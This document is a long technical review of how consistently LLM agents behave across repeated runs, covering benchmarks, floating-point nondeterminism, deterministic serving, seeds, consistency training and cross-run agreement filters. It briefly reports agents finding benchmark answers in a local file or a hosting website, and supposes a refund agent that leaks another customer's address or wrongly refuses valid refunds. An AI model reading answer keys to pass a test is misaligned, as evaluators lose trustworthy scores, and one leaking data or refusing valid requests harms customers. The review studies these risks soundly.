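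Gupta and colleagues propose fixing the number of searches to test directly whether answers become more consistent, but they have not done so. They did compare the agent with a simpler assistant that searches once and then answers, which gives some idea of what might be lost. The simpler assistant found the right page as often as the agent did (61.8% of runs), and the documents it retrieved supported 96% of its claims, against 83% for the agent. However, its answers were less complete, scoring 74% against 97%. An LLM judge graded both support and completeness, and nobody checked its grades against human ones.

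Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring just those steps. The early divergence is unsurprising because easy tasks took an average of only 1.9 tool calls and hard ones 3.0, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. An operator can't infer from this figure whether an agent that makes 50 calls also tends to diverge early. Even in these short tasks, monitoring only the first two steps would miss 40% of first differences.

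Early differences are still worth checking. In the documentation assistant, the first round of searches alone accounted for a fifth of the divergent pairs.

### Vague requests, rewording and tool faults

Four of the 19 office tasks were deliberately vague, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Argument similarity was 0.52 on the vague tasks and 0.72 on the clear ones, and similarity in tool order was 0.79 on the vague tasks and 0.89 on the clear ones. Yagubyan concludes that ambiguity affects consistency more than the choice of model does, and advises developers to clarify task descriptions before switching models.

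The data support the first half of that advice better than the second. The paper compares two statistics on different scales, Cohen's d for ambiguity (0.74) and the share of variance explained for the model (8%). On the second scale, ambiguity also explains about 8% of the variance in arguments. The raw differences are similar too, since vague tasks lowered argument similarity by 0.20 and the best model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.24 higher than the worst, GPT-4o. For tool order, the model explained 15% of the variance and ambiguity only about 5%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored well below the other models.

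The vague tasks also differed from the clear ones in what the agent had to do. Giving agents the same task in both vague and clear forms would better test how much clearer instructions help.

Rabanser and colleagues tested for brittleness by having GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They also simulated tool failures and changed the format of the data that tools returned. Each score is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1.

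On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. When questions were reworded, the median model kept 82% of its accuracy and the worst kept 66%. Most of the recent models handled rewording well on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does little damage, whereas on GAIA it can start the agent on a completely different search.

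The contrast between faults and rewording is large, but the fault test was mild. The software introduced a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of calls. According to the study's pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have reached the agent, which is about 2% of all calls. An agent that made ten calls would have had roughly a one in five chance of encountering a fault. An outage lasting several minutes would be a much harder test.

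The rewordings were also not always equivalent to the original questions. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewritten version names Paris, which removes a step. Other rewrites may have lost a detail the agent needed, so a drop in accuracy could reflect a worse question as well as brittleness. An operator who runs this test should have someone read the rewrites first.

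### Whether larger or more accurate models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs can differ more.

In some of these cases, the agent is consistent because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency on τ-bench is 0.76, not far below GPT-5.5's 0.83, but most of that consistency came from tasks it never solved. If there were three runs per task, the published figures imply that GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time, while Claude 3 Haiku solved between one and three.

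Gemini 3.5 Flash is a better example, because it is accurate and consistent. It belongs to Google's cheaper, faster line, but it matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on GAIA and had two fewer mixed tasks on τ-bench. It is also three months newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

On the office tasks, the smaller model in each pair also had the higher argument similarity. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.81 against 0.69 for GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.66 against 0.57 for GPT-4o. With only 19 tasks, the confidence intervals overlap in both pairs. These results are good evidence against assuming that a larger model will be more consistent, but weak evidence that a smaller one will be.

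Results from programming tasks look different. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) analysed 9,191 runs by six agents. They compared runs on features such as length, errors and the share spent editing files, giving more weight to features that better helped a classifier predict success. On repeated attempts at the same task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs had a similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.31 to 0.35 for three Llama models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 43% of its tasks, while the Llama models solved between 15% and 26%.

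The more accurate model was therefore more consistent, but Banerjee and Raichura warn that the harness could explain the gap, since all the Llama models ran in the same one. Within that harness, model size made little difference to consistency. The largest Llama model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest and solved 26% of tasks, compared with 15% for the smallest, but their similarity scores were 0.35 and 0.32, with overlapping confidence intervals.

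Accuracy and consistency were also linked in the business tasks that Li and colleagues ran. Claude Opus 5's lead over Qwen3.8-27B more than doubled when a task counted only if the model solved it on every run.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, since an agent that repeatedly fails a task scores well on outcome consistency but poorly on pass^k. For an operator choosing a model, pass^k on the tasks the model will actually perform is more useful, and neither model size nor average accuracy is a safe substitute.

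### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

According to the Princeton study, two years of progress raised accuracy considerably but reliability only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. For example, between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (run without extended reasoning) and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA rose from 33% to 63%, while outcome consistency went from 0.58 to 0.60.

Google's models did better. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose from 53% to 76% and outcome consistency from 0.73 to 0.83. The Flash models' consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Consistency can therefore improve substantially between generations, though it does not always.

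The claim rests on a broader index, which gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these weights and that other uses may call for different ones. On GAIA, the index rises from 0.72 for GPT-5.2 to 0.79 for GPT-5.5. More than three-quarters of that gain comes from robustness, mainly because GPT-5.2 coped badly with tool faults and GPT-5.5 did not. An operator who mostly cares about customers getting the same answer would see almost no progress between the two models.

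The raw scores also exaggerate how far gains in reliability lag behind gains in accuracy. The oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, averaged 17% accuracy over the two benchmarks, with a reliability index of 0.69. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 80%, with an index of 0.85. Accuracy rose by 63 points and the index by only 0.16, but the index started much closer to its maximum of 1. Accuracy rose by 76% of the possible amount, and reliability by 52%.

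The index's predictability measure works in the opposite direction. It uses the Brier score, which depends on how often the agent is right as well as on how well it judges itself. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy, so it would appear to become more reliable as its accuracy rose, even if it never learned to recognise a likely failure. On GAIA, models became better at estimating their overall success rate, but not noticeably better at telling which answers were wrong.

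Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The tracker's page on GPT-5.5 lists its overall consistency as 0.61 on GAIA, which involves web research, and 0.84 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. A company that tested the model only on customer service would therefore think it much more consistent than one that tested it only on web research.

Each benchmark also used a single harness, so a weakness in the harness could look like a weakness in the model. The Princeton team found several problems in its GAIA harness. A missing software component made the agent fail every task that involved an Excel file, which would have lowered accuracy and raised outcome consistency, because those tasks failed on every run. In other cases the agent could find the correct answers in a file on its own system or on a website that hosted the benchmark. The lag remained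 after the team fixed these faults for the final version. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat the tests in Claude Code and Codex, two widely used harnesses, which would show how much of the lag comes from the models.

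## Why identical requests give different runs, and how far this can be prevented

Agents can vary between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, so random token choice is only one source of inconsistency. Other sources are the arithmetic on the model's servers, how the harness assembles the context and handles errors, and the tools and data the agent relies on. An operator can remove some of these sources in production, but others only in tests.

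### How one token changes the outcome

Before picking a token, the software turns the model's scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with invented scores for a support agent's first move, treating each tool name as a single token:

| First move | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
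|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Hand the case to staff | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Refuse the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, any number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, and any number from 0.637 up to 0.839 selects the handoff to staff.

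Suppose the customer asks for the kettle refund in two runs, with the same message and the same shop records. If the draw is 0.50, the agent looks up the order, finds that the kettle arrived 21 days ago, reads the policy and refunds $40. If the draw is 0.70, the model writes the name of the other tool, the harness passes the case to staff, and the customer waits in a queue even though the request is clearly valid.

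Small chances of a different choice add up over a long run. If an agent makes its usual choice 95% of the time at each of 20 decision points, it follows its usual path for the whole run only 36% of the time. Many paths lead to the same result, so outcomes vary less than paths do.

### Why temperature zero does not give identical output

At temperature zero, no token is drawn at random, but the scores can still change slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains this with numbers that keep only three significant digits. 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

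Number formats used in practice behave the same way. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format for running models. BF16 has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so if they are added first, the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1.

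A language model's arithmetic consists largely of long sums. Programs called kernels compute these sums on graphics chips (GPUs), and many kernels split up a sum differently depending on how much other work there is. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel adding four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one request. If the request is alone, the kernel uses two processors, which compute a + b and c + d separately and then combine the results. If four requests share the batch, each processor has enough to do without splitting any sum, so one processor adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two orders of addition can give slightly different totals.

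Identical requests can give different outputs because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Neither the company running the agent nor its customer can see or control this. A server that received the same set of requests in the same batches would repeat its output. The variation is often blamed on a GPU's processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

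The output can also depend on whether the server has stored its calculations for earlier text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server groups its sums differently if it reads 150 tokens at once than if it reads 100 and generates the next 50. Agents are likely to encounter this often, because each round resends the earlier text and the server may or may not still have those calculations.

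Most of these tiny differences have no effect at temperature zero, because the most probable token usually leads by a wide margin. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With different hardware settings, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities directly for four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The variation was similar for all of them. It was substantial for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. The variation also affects runs above temperature zero, because the same random draw can select a different token if the probabilities have shifted.

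### How much the arithmetic changes

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 completions said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

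Once two outputs differ by a token, they rarely converge again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs differed again almost immediately after it.

The wording changes far more often than the substance. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of load. Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16. These figures are for single answers, but an agent calls its model many times. If each call had a 2.5% chance of producing a different decision, a run of 20 calls would have about a 40% chance of at least one different decision.

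Long reasoning gives small differences more opportunity to grow. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three problems because the competition has only 30. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the standard deviation was 1 point. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the standard deviation to zero on AIME and 0.1 points on MATH500. More precise numbers make rounding errors smaller, but the order of the additions can still vary, so identical output isn't guaranteed.

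### Differences from the harness, the tools and the data

Even if the arithmetic is repeatable, the model may not receive the same context twice. If the refund agent's harness searches for two policy paragraphs, an update to the search index might replace the paragraph on delivery dates with one on damaged goods. A timestamp in the system prompt, a new tool or a newly stored memory also changes the context. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a model call with a different context is not a repeat of the first, even if the customer's message is the same.

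The harness then turns the model's output into a tool call. If the model leaves out a bracket, the harness may prompt it again or pass the case to staff. Time limits add variation. With a five-second limit, an order lookup succeeds if it takes 4.9 seconds but fails if it takes 5.1. The agent may recover, but the error message stays in the context for every later round.

The same tool call can also return different results. The order database might list the kettle as in transit on Monday and as delivered on Tuesday, and the agent should respond differently. An operator who compares only the customer's messages would see this as inconsistency, although the agent is responding correctly to a change in the order's status.

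### What repeatable arithmetic costs

Batch-invariant kernels slow a server down because they must add numbers the same way for every batch size, even when another way would be faster. Other developers have since reduced this slowdown in several ways.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes an optimised version for SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers. This version still applies to every request in a batch, even when only one needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues found that with one such request in a batch of 11, SGLang's deterministic mode cut the speed of the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

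LLM-42 makes output repeatable only for the requests that need it. It generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, which keeps the order of additions the same. If a recomputed token differs from the original, the system discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction.

Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but process each prompt alone, then pad every later batch to the same size with dummy entries. Xin and colleagues identify the few values through which the batch affects kernel choice and fix them before the server starts.

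| Method | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) | 62% more time (42 seconds against 26 for 1,000 short outputs) |
| SGLang's deterministic mode (LMSYS, September 2025) | 34% more time on average |
| Checking selected requests (Gond and colleagues, January 2026) | 2% fewer tokens per second when one request in 11 needs it |
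| Batches of fixed size (Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) | 68% more time per generation step |
| Fixed choice of kernel (Xin and colleagues, November 2026) | 4–17% more time per output token |

The figures come from different models, hardware and loads, so the table does not rank the methods reliably. Load has a large effect on the slowdown. When Xin and colleagues tested the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another common serving program, each token took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as usual. Some of the largest slowdowns occurred when servers received requests faster than they could process them, so a queue built up. The speed of Xin and colleagues' own method also depends on the traffic. When the traffic changed, the method took up to 4.17 times as long with its old settings as with the best settings for the new traffic.

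The newest results suggest that arithmetic can now be made repeatable with little overhead. DeepSeek designed batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead they add to token generation as negligible.

A deterministic mode does not always make the arithmetic fully repeatable. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two deterministic configurations each of vLLM and SGLang, comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the prompt was divided, and the reuse of earlier calculations. Three of the four configurations matched on every comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, but all four had mismatches in every category with Gemma3-4B, and one matched on only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. These figures overstate the effect on output, because a mismatch in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged. An operator who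 needs exact repetition still needs to test for it on the model and settings in use.

Qin and colleagues also built a server program with a formal proof that its scores do not depend on the batch or on stored calculations. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but the program is slower than ordinary serving.

These guarantees hold only for one model on one server setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, the kernels, the number format or the number of GPUs running the model. Operators who use a model through a provider's API can't turn on deterministic serving unless the provider offers it.

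### What seeds, recordings, instructions and code can fix

A seed sets the starting point of the pseudo-random number generator, so the same seed produces the same draws. If the probabilities are also the same, the model picks the same tokens. Ordinary seeds can fail on a shared server, where the draws may depend on the batch, so SGLang lets users set a seed for each request. However, Xin and colleagues found that outputs from this seeded mode still changed whenever another request in the batch used a different method of choosing tokens.

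Fixing the seed also doesn't improve the agent's decisions. If the refund agent approves the kettle refund with 60% of seeds, an operator who fixes one seed has a 40% chance of picking one that leads the agent to refuse.

A more serious limitation is that seeds and deterministic serving guarantee the same output only for exactly the same input. Two customers with the same valid claim will have different names, order numbers and ways of writing, so the agent can still approve one and refuse the other. Repeating either request would give the same answer every time, which makes the unequal treatment harder to notice.

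Recorded tool results remove variation in the data during tests, as Yagubyan's simulated tools did. But a recording contains results only for the calls that the original run made. If a new run makes a different call, such as one for the customer's purchase history, the recording has no result to return, and the operator needs a simulated database. In production, the agent has to use live data.

Clearer instructions can reduce variation by making one move much more likely than the others. Suppose the system prompt tells the refund agent to look up the order first, and this raises that move's score in the earlier table from 2.5 to 5.5. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 64% to 97%. The work of Fu and colleagues suggests that this would also reduce the effect of numerical noise, which is smaller for probabilities close to 1. Yagubyan's agents were less consistent on vague tasks,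 though those tasks also differed from the clear ones in other ways. Instructions can't cover every case, and the model may not follow them.

Taking a decision away from the model altogether is more reliable. In the shop, ordinary code could look up the order and fetch the policy before the model receives the message. It could also check whether 21 days is within the 30-day limit. This removes variation in the order of those steps and in the calculation. The model would still have to work out what the customer wants and write the reply, and it could make mistakes in either. This also makes the system less flexible, because the code handles only the situations its programmers foresaw. For example, the fixed-search assistant that Gupta and colleagues tested gave less complete answers than their agent.

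Code can also check the agent's decisions without planning its steps. Hydari and Iqbal recommend validating consequential actions and their arguments before they take effect. A check on the refund tool could reject any amount above the purchase price, however the agent arrived at it. The shop would need a separate check for refusals, because an agent that wrongly refuses a refund never calls the refund tool.

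### Training a model to be more consistent

Operators who can retrain their model can also train it to behave more consistently between runs. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that compares two independent runs from the same starting point, step by step. Each pair of actions gets a distance d of 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if their relationship is unclear. The divergence is the expected value of d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

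Suppose two refund runs both look up the order. Then one reads the policy while the other asks the customer a question, and finally one approves the refund while the other refuses it. The three steps score 0, 0.5 and 1 for divergence, and each step's weight is γ times the previous one's. With γ at 0.9, the total is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.26. A small neural network learns to predict the divergence from the conversation so far, and further training rewards the agent when the predicted value is low.

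Abichandani and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, at temperature zero. They measured variation as the standard deviation of a progress score across eight runs, divided by the mean score. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use, variation fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for the smaller model and from 0.38 to 0.28 for the larger one. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, it fell from 1.32 to 0.91 for the smaller model but rose from 0.78 to 0.89 for the larger one. They also tested newer Qwen-3.5 models, and overall variation fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

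Part of the improvement may come from higher scores rather than greater consistency, because the variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and it falls when the mean rises and the standard deviation stays the same. The smaller model's average on τ²-bench rose from 0.200 to 0.274, which would have lowered its variation from 1.32 to about 0.96 with no change in the standard deviation. A direct comparison of the larger model's actions also gives mixed results. Their measured divergence fell from 0.67 to 0.32 on ToolSandbox but did not change on τ²-bench.

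The training reward does not depend on whether the agent is right, so it can reinforce failure. Abichandani and colleagues found that average progress on one task fell from 0.375 to 0.125 after training. They used only eight test tasks per benchmark and excluded tasks on which at least one of the compared models made no progress, which would hide some cases of consistent failure. The results are promising for small models, but too limited to show that the method would make a large production agent dependable.

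### Whether determinism is desirable

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that forcing a model to give one repeatable output hides risk. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible outputs, and seeing one output doesn't reveal the others. Suppose the refund agent discloses another customer's address on 2% of runs when it samples its tokens. A test at temperature zero may produce the same harmless reply every time. A hundred sampled runs would have an 87% chance of exposing the problem at least once.

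Joshi and colleagues report that tests with a single deterministic output underestimate rare harmful outputs and failures on reworded requests. They add that determinism helps attackers, because a message that tricks the agent once will work every time. They prefer stable probabilities and meaning to identical text, but accept that identical text is valuable for debugging, regression tests (which check whether an update has broken anything) and some audits.

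Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, warns against dismissing unexplained numerical differences on the grounds that models are "already 'probabilistic'", and writes, "We reject this defeatism." An operator who accepts random changes in output as normal can miss a real software fault among them.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because repeatable arithmetic does not require temperature zero. According to LMSYS, SGLang accepts a seed for each request, so an operator can run the refund agent at a temperature of 1 with 100 different seeds and get a range of outputs. If the run with seed 37 discloses an address, the operator can reproduce it exactly, given the same tool results, and check whether a fix works. The argument of Joshi and colleagues therefore supports testing with more than one output, but gives little reason to keep arithmetic that changes with the load.

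Variation caused by server load is also a poor guide to what other outputs a model might produce. In the Feynman experiment, only 0.8% of completions contained "New York City". But a rounding difference can change which token is chosen only when the top tokens are almost tied, so the model must have given the two continuations about equal probability at that point. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would have shown this, whereas the 1,000 runs at temperature zero made the alternative look rare.

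For most operators, deterministic runs are therefore more useful in testing than in production. LMSYS recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, partly because it slowed serving, though the slowdown is now smaller. Deterministic serving is still of limited use in production because it cannot make an agent treat two differently worded claims alike.

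## Using disagreement between runs to catch errors

Differences between runs on the same input can help an operator find decisions that are likely to be wrong. Suppose the shop runs its refund agent three times on the same request, without letting it pay anything out. If all three runs reach the same decision, the shop carries it out. Otherwise, a staff member decides. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, so the method works on live requests.

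### Agreement, coverage and error rate

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) defines the agreement score as the share of runs that give the most common answer. If the agent approves the kettle refund in two runs and refuses it in one, the score is 2/3. The operator sets a threshold, and the agent acts only on cases whose scores reach it. Coverage is the share of cases that meet this threshold.

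When more runs must agree, the agent usually handles fewer cases but gets a smaller share of them wrong. With five runs of GPT-5 per question, Mehta measured 84% accuracy on the 75% of questions where at least three runs agreed. Requiring four to agree gave 87% accuracy on 62% of questions, and requiring all five gave 90% on 48%.

Three matching runs are weak evidence about any single case. If the agent is equally likely to approve or refuse a request, all three runs still agree a quarter of the time. Comparing runs reduces errors over many cases, and the operator has to measure by how much.

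*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to choose the threshold. The operator takes cases with known answers, calculates the error rate among accepted cases at each threshold, and adds a margin for chance. The operator then chooses the most permissive threshold at which this total still meets the target error rate.

### Filtering and voting in 8,000 runs

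Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from two of ten supplied paragraphs. The models could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Ten runs of a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model.

A model's accuracy was 82–87% on questions where it used at most two sequences and 41–65% on questions where it used four or more.

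Mehta then compared two ways of using three runs. Voting always gives the majority answer, while filtering gives an answer only if all three runs agree.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy with voting | Accuracy with filtering | Coverage with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
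| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting gained between 0 and 2 percentage points. Filtering gained 6 to 14 points for three models but only 1 point for Gemini.

The two gains are not directly comparable, because filtering leaves more than a third of the questions unanswered. Out of 100 questions, a single run of Claude gets 18.5 wrong. The filter lets 7.5 wrong answers through and sends 38 questions to a person. Sending 38 random questions to a person would have let 11.4 wrong answers through, so the filter does better than chance, but much of the reduction comes from answering fewer questions. A single run of Claude would have correctly answered about 71% of the questions the filter sends to a person.

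The same data show how unreliable single-run tests are for choosing a model. Mehta repeatedly drew one run per question for each model and ranked the four by accuracy. In 29.3% of draws, the order differed from the one based on all ten runs. Two pairs of models were less than two points apart, so many of these differences were probably swaps within those pairs.

### Why filtering beats voting

Suppose half of the shop's requests are easy, and the agent decides them correctly 80% of the time. The other half are hard, and it gets them right 40% of the time. A single run is right on 60% of requests overall.

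Voting over three runs raises accuracy on the easy requests to 90% but lowers it on the hard ones to 35%, because the wrong decision usually wins there. Overall accuracy rises by only 2 points, to 62%. Filtering keeps only the requests on which all three runs agree, which are 52% of the easy ones and 28% of the hard ones. The agent therefore handles 40% of all requests and gets 72% of those right.

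Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early mistakes. If an agent searches for the wrong person at the start, every later step builds on that search, and other runs may make the same mistake. Mehta contrasts these small gains with earlier work on single answers, where voting gained 5 to 17 points.

Detecting an error also does not supply the right answer. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested a check that asked a small model the same question in three other wordings and replaced its answer if too few of the answers matched. The agreement score ranked right answers above wrong ones 99% of the time. But every task ended with the same result as a single attempt, and the check used 4.32 times as many model calls.

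Sethi also warns that a test set can contain too few errors to show whether such a check works. In one of Sethi's comparisons, a significant result needed at least six changed outcomes, but the model had made only four errors. An operator should count the agent's errors on the test set before running a trial.

### Difficult questions and repeated errors

Hard questions may cause both disagreement and errors, so Mehta also compared questions of similar difficulty, measured by the average accuracy of all four models. Among the 132 easiest questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent questions shrank from 45 points to 17 for Gemini, from 33 to 7 for GPT-5, from 18 to 11 for Llama, and from 26 to about zero for Claude.

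On the 36 hardest questions, three of the four models were slightly less accurate when they were consistent. Part of that reversal came from the grading, which marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". Under a more lenient measure, consistency was associated with higher accuracy for all four models.

The difficulty of the requests therefore explains much of the link between agreement and accuracy. The filter is still useful, because a shop doesn't know in advance which requests will be hard for its agent.

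Filtering cannot catch an error that every run repeats, such as counting the 30 days from the order date. Mehta classed 5.5–10% of questions as consistently wrong, meaning the majority answer was wrong and the model used at most two action sequences. These errors limit how much extra runs help. Requiring five matching answers instead of three raised Claude's accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.4%.

That count understates the problem for Gemini. The table implies that three runs gave the same wrong answer for about 17% of questions, although Mehta classed only 9% as consistently wrong. Gemini apparently often reached the same wrong answer through different sequences of actions. The number of different sequences was a better warning sign than disagreement between Gemini's answers.

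The filter can also miss more of the errors when a model is more consistent. Mehta found that 61% of Claude's errors were consistent across runs, compared with 25% of Llama's. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar problem on graduate-level science questions answered without tools. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of the same questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Both models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

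Using a different model for one of the runs might expose some repeated errors. But in a smaller test, Ding found that GPT models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

### The agent's own confidence

Asking an agent how confident it is takes less compute because it needs only a single run. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, with the full conversation still in context. The researchers evaluated the ratings for calibration and discrimination.

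Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. To score it, cases are grouped by similar confidence, and the average gap between confidence and success rate across the groups is subtracted from 1. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

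Suppose two agents each decide ten refund requests and get eight right:

| | Confidence on the 8 right decisions | Confidence on the 2 wrong decisions | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent D | 60% | 50% | 0.58 | 1 |

Discrimination matters more than calibration for filtering. Agent C's confidence is accurate on average, but it doesn't help the shop decide which cases to check. Agent D's confidence is off by 40 points on eight cases and 50 on two, yet the shop could catch both errors by sending every case below 55% to staff.

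On τ-bench's airline tasks, Princeton University's tracker lists a calibration score of 0.73 and an AUROC of 0.57 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5. The better calibration could come entirely from higher accuracy, which rose from 60% to 79.5%. With the same rise in accuracy, the calibration score of an agent that always reported 90% confidence would have gone from 0.70 to 0.90. The rise in AUROC is more encouraging, but it is based on only 26 tasks, and the Princeton group found no such general improvement on GAIA.

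In Mehta's study, disagreement between runs identified errors better than stated confidence did. On 100 questions with five runs each, AUROC was 0.65 for disagreement and 0.52 for stated confidence with Claude, 0.73 and 0.55 with GPT-5, and 0.74 and 0.48 with Llama. Combining the two signals did not improve on disagreement alone.

### Newer tests on agents that use tools

Later studies with more varied tasks give less clear results. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B ten times per task in a simulated household, a set of app interfaces and an online shop. They tested how well each signal predicted whether the agent would succeed on at least half of its runs. Mehta's count of action sequences had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for stated confidence.

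The count was close to useless on the app tasks, which took an average of 16 to 28 steps. In runs that long, a single extra step makes two sequences count as different, even if the agent made the same important decisions in both. Ma and colleagues instead compare actions only where two runs reached the same state. For the refund agent, that could mean comparing what it does in each run after reading both the order and the policy, whichever it read first. Their method raised the average AUROC to 0.81. It worked less well in the online shop (0.64–0.72), where the agent failed some tasks every time despite behaving consistently.

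Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models on customer-service and other tool-use tasks. They compared one run at temperature zero with three more at 0.7. The best measure of agreement between actions had an average AUROC of 0.71, and the best self-assessment had 0.69. That difference is too small to favour either method, especially since the averages use the best of four action measures but only two kinds of self-assessment. Agreement between final messages did worse, at 0.60, so operators should compare the runs' actions rather than their final messages.

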